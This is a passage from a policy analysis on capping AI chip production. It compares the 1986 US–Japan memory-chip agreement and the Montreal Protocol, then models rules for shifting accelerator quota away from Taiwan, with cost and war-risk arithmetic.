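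The United States and China could try to settle Taiwan's quota without including Taiwan in the talks, but Taiwan could still block much of the plan. Inspectors would need permission from Taiwan's government to enter the fabs, and the government could use Article 22 to refuse to approve new TSMC fabs abroad.

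## The 1986 US–Japan chip agreement and the Montreal Protocol

Two earlier government limits on supply help show how a cap on AI chip production might affect where chips are made. In 1986 the United States persuaded Japan to restrain its exports of memory chips. A year later, the Montreal Protocol limited each member country's production of chemicals that destroy ozone.

### Price floors and output cuts

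The 1986 dispute was mostly about DRAM, the memory that computers use while they are running. Each generation was named for the number of bits a chip could store, such as 64K, 256K or 1M. Prices collapsed in 1985, and Tech Monitor put the losses for 1985–86 at $2 billion for American memory makers and a reported $4 billion for Japanese ones. Several American companies stopped making DRAM and accused their Japanese competitors of dumping, or selling below cost.

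Japan settled the dumping cases by accepting price floors. *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (Flamm 1993) explains that the US Commerce Department set a separate floor for each Japanese company every quarter, using the company's own cost reports. Some of the underlying figures were two quarters old. Old figures could make the floor too high because, by the industry's rule of thumb, the cost of a chip fell 28% each time cumulative output doubled. If cumulative output had doubled since the quarter the figures covered, a floor that ignored the fall in cost would be 39% above the current cost. The first floors appeared in August 1986, and by late September the American price of a 256K chip had almost doubled, according to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996).

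The price floors covered only exports to the United States, but Washington also expected Japan to stop its companies from selling cheaply elsewhere. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) tried to do this by restricting supply. It published production forecasts and, in February 1987, urged companies to cut output by 10%. MITI couldn't legally force them to comply, but it could delay their export licences. Many companies evaded the rules at first. Irwin describes traders who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States in car boots, about 25,000 at a time.

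In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The administration attributed $135 million of this to continued dumping in other countries and $165 million to slow progress on American chip sales in Japan. Japanese companies then followed MITI's guidance more closely, and by November the administration had lifted the tariffs tied to dumping.

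### Prices and profits

The price of a 256K DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, by Irwin's figures, although a DRAM generation normally gets much cheaper as it ages. Prices for immediate delivery roughly quadrupled in early 1988.

The floors can't directly explain this increase, because American buyers were paying well above them from late 1987 to late 1989. Flamm considers three other explanations: producers misjudged demand or yields, MITI's guidance held back output and investment, or the producers colluded. Irwin thinks the main cause was growing demand from computer makers, with MITI's cuts adding to the shortage. The timing supports him, because a new plant took 18 to 30 months to reach mass production. Any plants that companies decided not to start in 1987 could not have produced chips in volume until mid-1988 at the earliest. MITI's guidance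 on investment is therefore probably a better explanation for why the shortage lasted than for why it began.

Japanese producers profited from the agreement. Market analysts cited by Irwin put their 1988 profits on 1-megabit memory chips alone at $1.2 billion. Baldwin (1994) argues in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the price floor guaranteed above-normal profits to memory makers, with Japanese firms holding about 90% of the market. Irwin also reports a rough calculation by the economists Hufbauer and Elliott that foreign producers gained $835 million and American producers $260 million, while buyers lost $1.2 billion. TSMC could similarly profit from a cap on AI chips, which might make it more willing to accept a smaller quota.

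The agreement may also have helped Japanese companies learn to cooperate. In 1981 three of them tried to hold back output of 64K chips, but the attempt failed because two others would not cooperate. When demand weakened in 1989, the large producers cut output together and kept prices above the American minimums, although MITI had formally given up production controls. Someone who attended meetings of their managers told Flamm that each company brought printouts of every other company's output and capacity. Inspectors enforcing an AI chip quota would collect the same kind of data, and would need to keep each producer's data from the others.

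EPROM, another type of memory chip, also had price floors, but its price did not surge in the same way. Irwin attributes the difference to the American companies that had stayed in the EPROM market, which left Japanese producers with a much smaller share. This is good evidence that having several established producers protects buyers when governments restrict one of them.

### Did the agreement create Korean competition?

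Irwin says that high prices "accelerated" the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai into DRAM. Flamm calculated production shares from unpublished figures by the research firm Dataquest, and these only partly support the further conclusion that limiting the dominant producer diversified supply.

| Share of world DRAM output, by companies' home country | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
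| 64K: Japan | 67% | 57% | 41% | 21% |
| 64K: South Korea | 10% | 17% | 37% | 45% |
| 256K: Japan | 82% | 66% | 64% | 62% |
| 256K: United States | 15% | 24% | 28% | 25% |
| 256K: South Korea | 2% | 9% | 7% | 10% |
| 1M: Japan | 99% | 88% | 70% | 60% |
| 1M: United States | 1% | 6% | 14% | 21% |
| 1M: South Korea | 0% | 2% | 11% | 15% |

Japan's share fell in every generation after 1986, but some of that decline would have happened anyway. Japanese companies tended to start each new generation first and lost share as others caught up. Their share of 256K output had already fallen from 92% in 1984 to 82% in 1986. It then fell 16 points in the next year, much faster than before, so the agreement may well have contributed.

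South Korean companies had also invested before the agreement. They made 4% of the world's 64K chips in 1985. A plant started when the two governments signed in September 1986 would not have reached mass production before 1988, so the companies' gains in 1987 must have come mainly from plants already running or under construction. Their most impressive figure, 45% of 64K output in 1989, is for a chip that Japanese companies were abandoning. Their share of 256K output fell in 1988, when prices were highest.

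The higher prices could still have helped them survive and pay for their next plants. If the losses of 1985–86 had continued, some might have given up. The agreement probably sped up a change that had already begun, but it is weak evidence that a limit on Taiwan would create new producers.

Much of the later shift to South Korea had other causes. The Globalist's *Memory Loss* says that Japanese companies left DRAM when they ran short of cash after Japan's financial bubble burst. The United States did not consistently welcome South Korean producers. In 1992 Micron, an American DRAM maker, accused them of dumping. The Commerce Department first calculated dumping margins of up to 87%, then reduced them to between 1% and 7%, but the companies still had to pay duties.

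### Companies and places

The table shows where companies had their headquarters, which may not be where they made the chips. Texas Instruments, one of two independent American companies that still made DRAM, had plants in Japan. Motorola bought unpackaged chips from Toshiba and assembled them in Malaysia. U.S. Memories, an attempt to build a new American producer, collapsed in January 1990 because too few computer companies would invest or commit to buying its chips.

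Some production did move to the United States, where Japanese companies opened factories to avoid the price floors. But four of them had announced plans for American plants as early as 1981, also to reduce trade friction, and three postponed their expansion plans during the 1985 slump. A trade limit can evidently influence where a dominant company builds, though weak demand can undo the effect.

The agreement's 20% target also applied to companies. In a secret side letter, Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would supply slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years. The US government treated this as a promise, but Japan denied having guaranteed anything. The foreign share rose from 8.5% in mid-1986 to 13.4% in early 1991. A new agreement in 1991 moved the deadline to the end of 1992, and the share reached 20.2% in the last quarter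 of that year. By mid-1993 it had fallen to about 18%.

Irwin thinks pressure from MITI and a larger American presence in Japan probably explain most of the increase. The target therefore seems to have worked, though slowly and under threat of sanctions. It did not require companies to make any chips outside Japan, and its reference to "foreign-based firms" seems to include chips that Texas Instruments made in Japan. A quota meant to protect buyers from a war would have to specify the place of production.

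Moving only the last step of production can leave manufacturers dependent on the original supplier. In 1960 MITI set quotas and minimum prices for Japanese transistor radios sold to the United States. Manufacturers in Hong Kong then undercut the Japanese radios with ones built from Japanese transistors. According to Flamm, MITI suspended transistor exports to Hong Kong in May 1962 and later restricted them. Hong Kong's factories depended on Japan for the main component, much as an accelerator fab in Arizona depends on Taiwan for packaging.

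### Why memory chips are a poor match for accelerators

The biggest difference from a world cap is that the 1986 agreement limited only Japan. American and South Korean companies could respond to high prices by making more chips. Under a world cap, they could do so only if the new agreement gave them more quota.

DRAM chips were also almost perfectly interchangeable, so a computer maker could replace an NEC chip with a Samsung one without redesigning much. Companies in Japan, the United States, Europe and South Korea already made them. An accelerator designer who leaves TSMC, by contrast, has to redesign the chip for a less proven process. The newcomers of the 1980s had an easier task but still took years to win a large share.

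### Production limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol comes closer to a production cap. It originally covered mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The 1987 version of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* limited each country's CFC production to close to its 1986 level, then to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The parties later agreed to end production for most uses.

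This froze each country's share of production while lowering the total cap. The treaty let a country exceed its limit by 10% of its 1986 production, or 15% from 1998, to supply developing countries or to take over production from another party. It also weighted each chemical by how much ozone it could destroy, so that countries couldn't meet their limits by switching to more harmful ones. A quota on total computing power would similarly weight each accelerator by its performance.

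### Transferring production

The current version of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* lets a country transfer any part of its production limit to another for one or more control periods, which are normally a year each. Their combined production must stay within their combined limits. For example, if country A may make 80 units and country B 20, A can transfer 10 units to B, so that A may make 70 and B 30. Both must notify the Secretariat of the terms and duration by the time the transfer starts, but they don't need permission from the other members.

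The 1987 rules were narrower. At least one of the two countries had to have made less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986, and the purpose had to be "industrial rationalization". The *Montreal Protocol* defines this as a transfer of production between parties to achieve "economic efficiencies" or to respond to expected shortages caused by plant closures. A country could, for example, close a small plant and let a neighbour make its share more cheaply. That would concentrate production, but the current clause requires no particular purpose, so governments could also use it to spread production out.

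Some governments extended the system to companies. A European Union regulation (2009) also counts a transfer between two producers in the same member state as industrial rationalisation. In the United States, companies used up allowances when they made or imported the chemicals, and could trade these allowances at home or abroad with certain restrictions, according to the Federal Register (1995). For a trade with another country, the Code of Federal Regulations required that country's government to agree to the change in its own permitted amount, so companies could trade without undermining the national limits.

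The rules do not show how much production has moved. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) summarises 16 topics, from exports to stockpiles, but not transfers of production. The clause is good evidence that governments will accept transferable production limits, but not that transfers have changed where factories operate. Evidence of that would have to include a documented transfer and its size.

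### Plants under construction

Any base year penalises countries whose new plants open just after it. The Protocol dealt with this by letting a developed country add the output of an unfinished plant to its 1986 production, on these conditions:

- The plant was under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature.
- National legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987.
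- The country completed it by the end of 1990.
- The extra production did not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kg per person a year.

The legislation requirement suited a planned economy such as the Soviet Union, where five-year plans were law. It also stopped governments from inventing plans for new plants in the last months of the negotiations. The extra production allowed by the clause raised the world total, so no other country had to give up any of its own, as it would have under a flat cap. A similar clause in an AI chip agreement could cover TSMC's unfinished fabs in Arizona and Japan.

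### Why refrigerants are a poor match for accelerators

A CFC is the same chemical wherever a company makes it, and factories in several countries could already produce it. A factory with spare capacity could use a transferred production allowance almost immediately. But a one-year transfer of AI chip quota would be useless to a country without a suitable fab, and few companies would spend years building one for quota that might soon expire.

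Governments were also phasing out the product that the allowances covered. A country that transferred some of its CFC production gave up a few years of sales, whereas Taiwan would be giving up part of an industry it expects to depend on for decades. CFC plants also gave a country little advantage over rival states. China would have a much stronger reason to object to AI chip production moving to the United States than any government had to object to a neighbour making more CFCs.

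## Four ways to allot quota outside Taiwan

Al Ramiah and colleagues would let governments adjust chip quotas as risks, demand, stockpiles and "geopolitical stability" change, but they don't explain how. At least four rules could move quota away from Taiwan:

- Growth rule: Taiwan's quota stays fixed, and other territories get every increase in the cap.
- Falling ceiling: no territory may make more than a set share of the cap, and that share falls in stages.
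- Tradable quota: the same ceiling applies to where companies make chips, but territories can sell or lease their quota.
- Standby quota: fabs abroad get extra quota that they may use only if Taiwan's output stops.

These four methods are worked illustrations, not published proposals. The table starts from the earlier example, in which the cap is 100 units a year and Taiwan makes 90. The cap is assumed to grow 10% a year under the growth rule and stay flat under the others. The ceiling is assumed to reach 60% in year five, and the standby quota is assumed to be 30 units.

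| Illustration, year five | Taiwan makes | Others may make | Taiwan's share | World output if fabs abroad still make only 10 | World output in the first year of an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-based freeze | 90 | 10 | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| Growth rule | 90 | 71 | 56% | 100 | 71 |
| Falling ceiling | 60 | 40 | 60% | 70 | 40 |
| Tradable quota | 60 | 40 | 60% | 70 | 40 |
| Standby quota | 90 | 10, or 40 in an outage | 90% | 100 | 31 |

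The last column assumes that the fabs abroad are ready and don't depend on Taiwan for packaging.

### Changing what existing fabs make

TSMC could move accelerator production out of Taiwan without moving the rest of the island's chip industry. Accelerators used only about 12% of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes phone and server processors at 4 nm, and Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a version of the same process. TSMC could make more Blackwell processors there and move the phone chips to the lines in Taiwan that now make Blackwell. Both sites would produce as many wafers as before.

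TSMC already shifts capacity between products and processes. On its July 2026 call, C.C. Wei said general-purpose and AI processors use the same kind of leading-edge technology, and that TSMC works with customers to balance wafer supply between the two types. TSMC is also converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to 3 nm work and moving capacity between its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes. It was still doing both in October, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. Swapping products within one process should be easier than converting machines, because the fab mainly needs new masks and some test runs.

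Fabs outside Taiwan have enough wafer capacity for a swap at 2025 volumes. Moving 30% of accelerator production would take about 10,000 wafers a month, half of what TSMC originally planned for its first Arizona fab. But the number of wafers needed rises with demand. In January TSMC forecast that its AI revenue would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year for five years, and in July Wei said the outlook had strengthened. If wafer use grew 55% a year from 2025, the same 30% would take about 37,000 wafers a month in 2028. TSMC's first two Arizona fabs and its second Kumamoto fab might have capacity for 55,000 a month by then, assuming that the second Arizona fab is as large as the first and that the new fabs reach full output quickly. Accelerators would take two-thirds of that capacity, and Apple and AMD would have to give up most of their American-made chips. Revenue probably grows faster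 than wafer use, so this may overstate the problem, but diversifying would still be easier under an early cap than a late one.

Such a swap isn't possible for packaging, because hardly any plants abroad now do similar work for other products. Moving 30% of TSMC's end-of-2025 CoWoS capacity would mean building lines for about 21,000 wafers a month.

An allocation rule should therefore count an accelerator as foreign only if its processor is both made and packaged outside Taiwan. By that definition the foreign share today is close to zero, so the 10 units in the illustration are an overestimate, and no rule could shift much production before Amkor's Arizona plant opens, which is due to happen in early 2028.

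### Giving growth to other territories

The growth rule is the easiest for Taiwan to accept, because it keeps its 90 units. Taiwan's share after *n* years is 90% divided by (1 + *g*)ⁿ, where *g* is the yearly growth of the cap, so how fast the share falls depends entirely on *g*.

| Growth of the cap | Cap after five years | Taiwan's share after five years | Time until its share is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
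| 0% a year | 100 | 90% | never |
| 2% a year | 110 | 82% | 20 years |
| 5% a year | 128 | 71% | 8 years |
| 10% a year | 161 | 56% | 4 years |

The rule works quickly only if the cap rises quickly, which could defeat the purpose of having a cap. If the cap rose 10% a year, the world would make 61% more accelerators in year five than at the start, far beyond the modest expansion in MIRI's draft treaty. Newer chips would also be faster. Governments that wanted a strict limit on AI would have to loosen it to protect the supply of chips.

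The direct cost is low because no production lines close and no machines sit idle. But fabs outside Taiwan would still have to expand from 10 units to 71 in five years, a large increase for places that have almost no packaging capacity yet.

If producers outside Taiwan are late, world output stops growing but doesn't fall. Suppose they stay at 10 units for three years while the cap rises to 133. World output remains at 100, and buyers get none of the promised increase. Taiwan would probably offer to make the missing chips, and accepting the offer would bring its share back up.

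The parties would also need a rule for unused quota. Over those three years, fabs abroad would leave about 64 units unused. If the fabs could save these units for later, they might use them all in one year and push that year's output far above the cap. Letting unused quota lapse at the end of each year removes this risk.

### A falling ceiling on each territory's share

A ceiling on Taiwan's share works even when total production isn't growing, so it suits a strict cap best. If the ceiling starts at 90% and falls six points a year, Taiwan's quota drops to 60 units in year five. Over the five years, Taiwan gives up 90 units, equal to its output in the base year. Product swaps could keep its fabs full, but some of its packaging lines would have no other work.

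The ceiling applies to every territory, so it would also keep production from becoming as concentrated in Arizona as it is in Taiwan. Two territories could share all production under a 60% ceiling, but a 40% ceiling would require at least three. Requiring three might reassure Beijing that the quota would not all go to the United States. A ceiling would also limit what China could gain by taking Taiwan, if the agreement treated the two as one territory afterward.

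The main weakness is that world output falls if fabs abroad are late. If they still make only 10 units when Taiwan's limit reaches 60, the world total drops to 70. The limit should be a share of the cap, because basing it on actual output would cut supply much further. If Taiwan were limited to 60% of actual output, it could make only 15 units alongside the 10 from abroad, since 15 is 60% of 25, and the world would lose three-quarters of its supply.

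The parties could let Taiwan use any quota that fabs abroad can't fill. That keeps world output at 100 but weakens the incentive to finish those fabs, especially for TSMC, which would make the chips either way. A fee on the returned units could restore the incentive. In the earlier examples, making the processor in Arizona adds about $220 to the cost of an accelerator, including the return on capital, so a fee above that would make delay more expensive than moving. Companies would still need some relief from the fee for delays they couldn't prevent, such as slow permits.

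Production is unlikely to exceed the cap as long as the limits change on fixed dates. It could do so if Taiwan had started chips under returned quota and a fab abroad opened before those chips were finished, so the parties should settle each year's returns in advance.

### Trading quota under the ceiling

Under the two rules above, someone still has to decide which foreign fabs get the quota. Trading leaves that decision to companies and governments. Taiwan could keep ownership of all 90 units, use 60 on the island, and lease the other 30 to the highest bidders abroad.

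The ceiling is essential because Taiwan is the cheapest place to make accelerators, and unrestricted trade would tend to send quota back there. One-year transfers like those in the Montreal Protocol would be too short for a company building a fab, which would need to lease quota for perhaps ten years or more.

Letting companies trade quota should lower the cost of moving production. Silicon from a newcomer with poor yields could add about $2,400 to the cost of an accelerator, compared with about $220 for silicon from TSMC's Arizona fab. If governments gave a third of the foreign quota to such a newcomer, the average extra cost would be about $950 per accelerator. If the newcomer leased its quota to TSMC, the extra cost would fall to $220, but almost all production would stay with one company and the newcomer would learn nothing about making accelerators. Governments that wanted to protect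 buyers from TSMC's failures as well as from a blockade would need a ceiling for companies too.

Taiwan does better than under a plain ceiling because it earns lease income. The 30 units are about 120,000 wafers at 2025 volumes, which would be worth $2.2 billion at $18,000 each and yield about 3.6 million processors. If each accelerator needs one processor and the lease costs $1,000 per accelerator, about 3% of a $30,000 accelerator price, Taiwan earns $3.6 billion a year, more than the wafer sales it gives up.

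Taiwan might earn even more by leasing nothing. Its remaining 60 units would cover about 7.2 million accelerators, so each 1% rise in their price would be worth around $2.2 billion. If holding back the other 30 units raised the price by 2%, and TSMC could capture the increase by charging more for wafers, the gain would exceed the lost lease income. Losing 30% of world supply would probably raise the price by much more than 2%. The agreement would therefore have to let its secretariat lease out any quota that Taiwan left idle.

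Trading quota helps with delays only when other fabs abroad have spare capacity. A company whose Arizona fab is late could lease its quota to a fab in Japan, but if every foreign fab is full, output falls as it would under a plain ceiling. Trading also adds a way to exceed the cap, since a seller and a buyer might both use the same unit of quota. A shared register that cancels the seller's right before issuing the buyer's would prevent this if inspectors check output against the register.

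### Standby quota

Under a standby quota, Taiwan keeps making 90 units in ordinary years, while fabs abroad make 10 and hold the right to make 30 more in an emergency. Until then, those fabs can make phone and server processors, and they would switch to accelerators when the emergency came, much as in the product swap above.

The 16-week lag between making a processor and shipping the accelerator reduces 30 extra units a year to about 21 in the first year of an outage, for a total of 31. This assumes that each fab has already tested the designs. When an analyst asked about competition from Samsung and Intel, Wei said that learning a new process, running test chips and preparing capacity takes about five years. He has an interest in making a switch between chipmakers sound hard, and Tesla's second version of AI5 took much less time. But an accelerator with no tested version at a foreign fab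 would probably arrive too late for most blockades, so TSMC's own fabs abroad are the natural place for standby quota.

Packaging is again the expensive part, because the plants would stand mostly idle. Suppose a plant for 30 units costs $5 billion (a guess) and lasts ten years, and investors expect an 8% annual return. The plant then costs $900 million a year, or $250 for each of the 3.6 million accelerators it could package. That is slightly more than the $220 it costs to make an accelerator abroad all the time. An idle plant also can't improve its yield. Giving it part of the 10 regular units would keep its staff in practice.

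If the standby plants are late, nobody notices until a crisis. World output stays at 100, so neither companies nor governments lose anything by delaying the work. Inspectors could test each plant yearly by having it make a small batch of accelerators, but governments would have to be willing to pay for the results.

The trigger for opening standby quota is the hardest part to design. If MIRI's Executive Council had to declare an emergency, China could block the declaration during its own blockade of Taiwan. An automatic trigger would avoid this problem. For instance, standby quota could open when Taiwan's monthly shipments stay below half their usual level for two months.

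Such a trigger could let output exceed the cap. In a customs quarantine, Taiwan's fabs might keep running and store the finished chips. After a year, Taiwan could release 90 units on top of the 31 from abroad, 21 more than the cap allows. In a false alarm, the fabs abroad might have up to 16 weeks of extra chips in progress, or about 9 units, before anyone stopped them. The parties could deduct the excess from later quotas, though a government that had just been blockaded might refuse.

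Standby quota also leaves the world with packaging lines for at least 130 units under a cap of 100. A country that withdrew from the agreement could use the spare lines at once. Beijing might therefore object more strongly to standby plants in the United States than to busy plants there.

### When moving production pays

Whether diversifying is worth its cost depends on how likely an outage is. Take accelerators worth *V* a year. If making them abroad adds a fraction *c* to their value, it costs *cV* every year. If companies make them in Taiwan, an outage of *D* years loses *DV* of output. With a chance *p* of an outage starting in any year, the average loss is *pDV* a year. Moving pays when

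*pDV* > *cV*, or *p* > *c* / *D*

| Extra cost of production abroad | Outage of 3 months | Outage of 1 year | Outage of 2 years | Outage of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 4% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 8% | 32% | 8% | 4% | 1.6% |

Each cell gives the yearly chance of an outage above which the move is worth its cost. The 0.4% row uses the Arizona wafer premium from the earlier example, and the 8% row represents a newcomer with poor yields. Five years is roughly how long it might take to replace destroyed fabs.

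If the chance of an outage is 1% a year, as in the earlier illustration, TSMC's Arizona production is worth its cost as protection against a one-year outage, even including the cost of capital. The newcomer's production isn't worth its cost even if the outage would last five years. A government could still support a newcomer for other reasons, such as protection against a failure at TSMC or the hope that the newcomer's costs will fall.

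The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer a lot.

The threshold of *c* / *D* assumes that production abroad survives the outage. If it survives only with probability *s*, the threshold rises to *c* / (*sD*). If *s* is 50%, perhaps for a fab in Japan during a wider war, the threshold doubles. If all packaging is in Taiwan, *s* is zero and moving wafer production is never worthwhile.

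It also values every chip at its normal price, although accelerators would be worth much more in a shortage. If their value tripled, the threshold would fall to a third of its level, for example from 2.5% to about 0.8% with an extra cost of 5% and a two-year outage. But accelerators already in data centres would keep running, and the parties might let fabs make up the lost output after the crisis. Both would reduce the loss and raise the threshold.

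Another drawback is that companies pay for fabs and packaging plants years before these produce anything. If an attack on Taiwan came in the meantime, companies would have spent the money on plants that could not yet replace the lost production.

*V* also doesn't measure the value of keeping the agreement balanced during a crisis. People who support a cap because they fear AI may care more about that balance than about the chips.

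### If moving production makes war more likely

The break-even formula holds the chance of war fixed. Believers in Taiwan's silicon shield would say that moving production away raises that chance. Suppose that Taiwan's share falls from 90% to 60% and the yearly chance of a two-year outage rises from 2% to 3% as a result.

| Illustration | Taiwan's share | Yearly chance of an outage | Average loss per year |
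|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 90% | 2% | 0.9 × 2% × 200 units = 3.6 units |
| After the move | 60% | 3% | 0.6 × 3% × 200 units = 3.6 units |

The world has paid for new plants, but the average loss of chips is unchanged. Every other harm of war, including the deaths, has become 50% more likely. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost $10.6 trillion, so an extra percentage point of annual risk costs $106 billion a year on average.

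A much smaller change in risk would cancel the benefit. If 12 million accelerators sell for $30,000 each, 30% of them are worth $108 billion a year. With a 2% yearly chance of a two-year outage, moving their production saves an average of about $4.3 billion a year, or about $3.5 billion after subtracting the extra cost of $220 per accelerator. Raising the yearly chance of war from 2% to about 2.03% would cancel that saving. This margin is probably smaller in practice, because many accelerators need two processors and so fewer would be sold. If accelerators were worth ten times as much in a crisis, the margin would still be only about 0.4 percentage points.

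By the same calculation, diversification is worth more if it makes conflict less likely. If it made a customs quarantine less tempting to China, and so cut the yearly chance of war from 2% to 1.9%, the average saving would be $10.6 billion, three times the net benefit from the chips themselves.

Nobody can estimate the chance of war to within a tenth of a percentage point, so whether a quota raises or lowers that chance matters more than the cost of a wafer in Arizona. An AI quota on its own probably changes the chance only slightly in either direction, and a product swap should change it especially little. The swap moves accelerator production to Arizona but phone processor production back to Taiwan, so the world depends on the island's fabs about as much as before.

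Standby quota protects Taiwan's income better than it protects the shield. Taiwan keeps 90% of production, but an attacker or a defender would care about what the world would lose in a war. Once the standby plants are running, that loss is about the same as under a 60% ceiling.

### Payments from quota revenue

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a precedent for paying producers to make less. Under the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the government used subsidies and penalties to persuade farmers to grow less. Congress funded the payments with a tax on companies that processed their crops, until the Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 1936.

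A chip agreement could raise money in a similar way, by charging a fee for each unit of quota. Replacing all $2.2 billion of Taiwan's lost wafer sales would take a fee of about $180 on each of the 12 million accelerators, or 0.6% of the price. The fee might not raise accelerator prices, because a cap fixes the supply and the price then depends on how much buyers will pay. A modest fee would come out of the extra profit that chipmakers and designers earn from scarcity.

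Compensation should go mainly to the workers and suppliers in Taiwan who lose from the move, rather than to TSMC's shareholders. With a product swap, the losses would be mostly in packaging. Paying by the number of units moved would be simple, but it would overpay whenever Taiwan's fabs replaced those units with other chips. Paying for proven losses would be fairer but much slower.

Leasing quota has an advantage because the buyers pay Taiwan directly. Payments from a common fund would depend on an institution in which China has a veto, so China could hold them up in any dispute with Taiwan.

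### Keeping research and the newest node in Taiwan

The agreement could also keep the most valuable work in Taiwan. It could limit foreign quota to older processes, which would make something like the N-2 rule part of an international agreement, and it could commit TSMC to keeping its main research on the island.

This costs other countries little while accelerators use 3 to 5 nm processes, but it will cost more later. Observer reports that the 2 nm process brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that Wei expects capacity for the 2 nm family to more than double in 2027. TSMC says its 1.4 nm process, due in 2028, will use 25–30% less power than 2 nm at the same speed. If each generation saves about that much, a chip two generations behind needs nearly twice the power for the same work. Data centres that bought accelerators made outside Taiwan would pay more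 for electricity, or governments would have to subsidise them.

If a war stopped the research in Taiwan, fabs elsewhere could still replace worn-out accelerators, while progress towards faster ones would slow. Supporters of a cap might not mind the slowdown, but Nvidia and the US government would object strongly. TSMC's plans for Arizona already include a research centre, The Korea Times reports, so the US government may not agree to keep all such work in Taiwan.

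### Security commitments

By the arithmetic above, a security commitment could be worth far more to Taiwan than any payment, but only if Beijing believes it. If the commitment kept the yearly chance of war at 2% when moving production would otherwise have raised it to 3%, it would save $106 billion a year on average, about 50 times the lost wafer sales.

Taiwan could insist that the ceiling fall six points only in years when the promised weapons arrived, and return to its old level if deliveries stopped. TSMC's practice of converting machines between processes suggests that its fabs in Taiwan could take back accelerator production fairly quickly. The packaging lines would have to stay in working order, at some cost. Washington might still ignore the rule once it had its own plants, and Taiwan would have few ways to enforce it.

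A promise of fuel might be easier to keep than a promise of weapons. Part of the quota revenue could pay for more gas storage and a stronger grid, so that both the fabs and the population could keep their electricity for longer in a blockade. This might also shorten an outage, which would lower the expected loss whatever share of the quota stays in Taiwan. Although China could still bomb the gas tanks, it would find it harder to object to them than to missiles.
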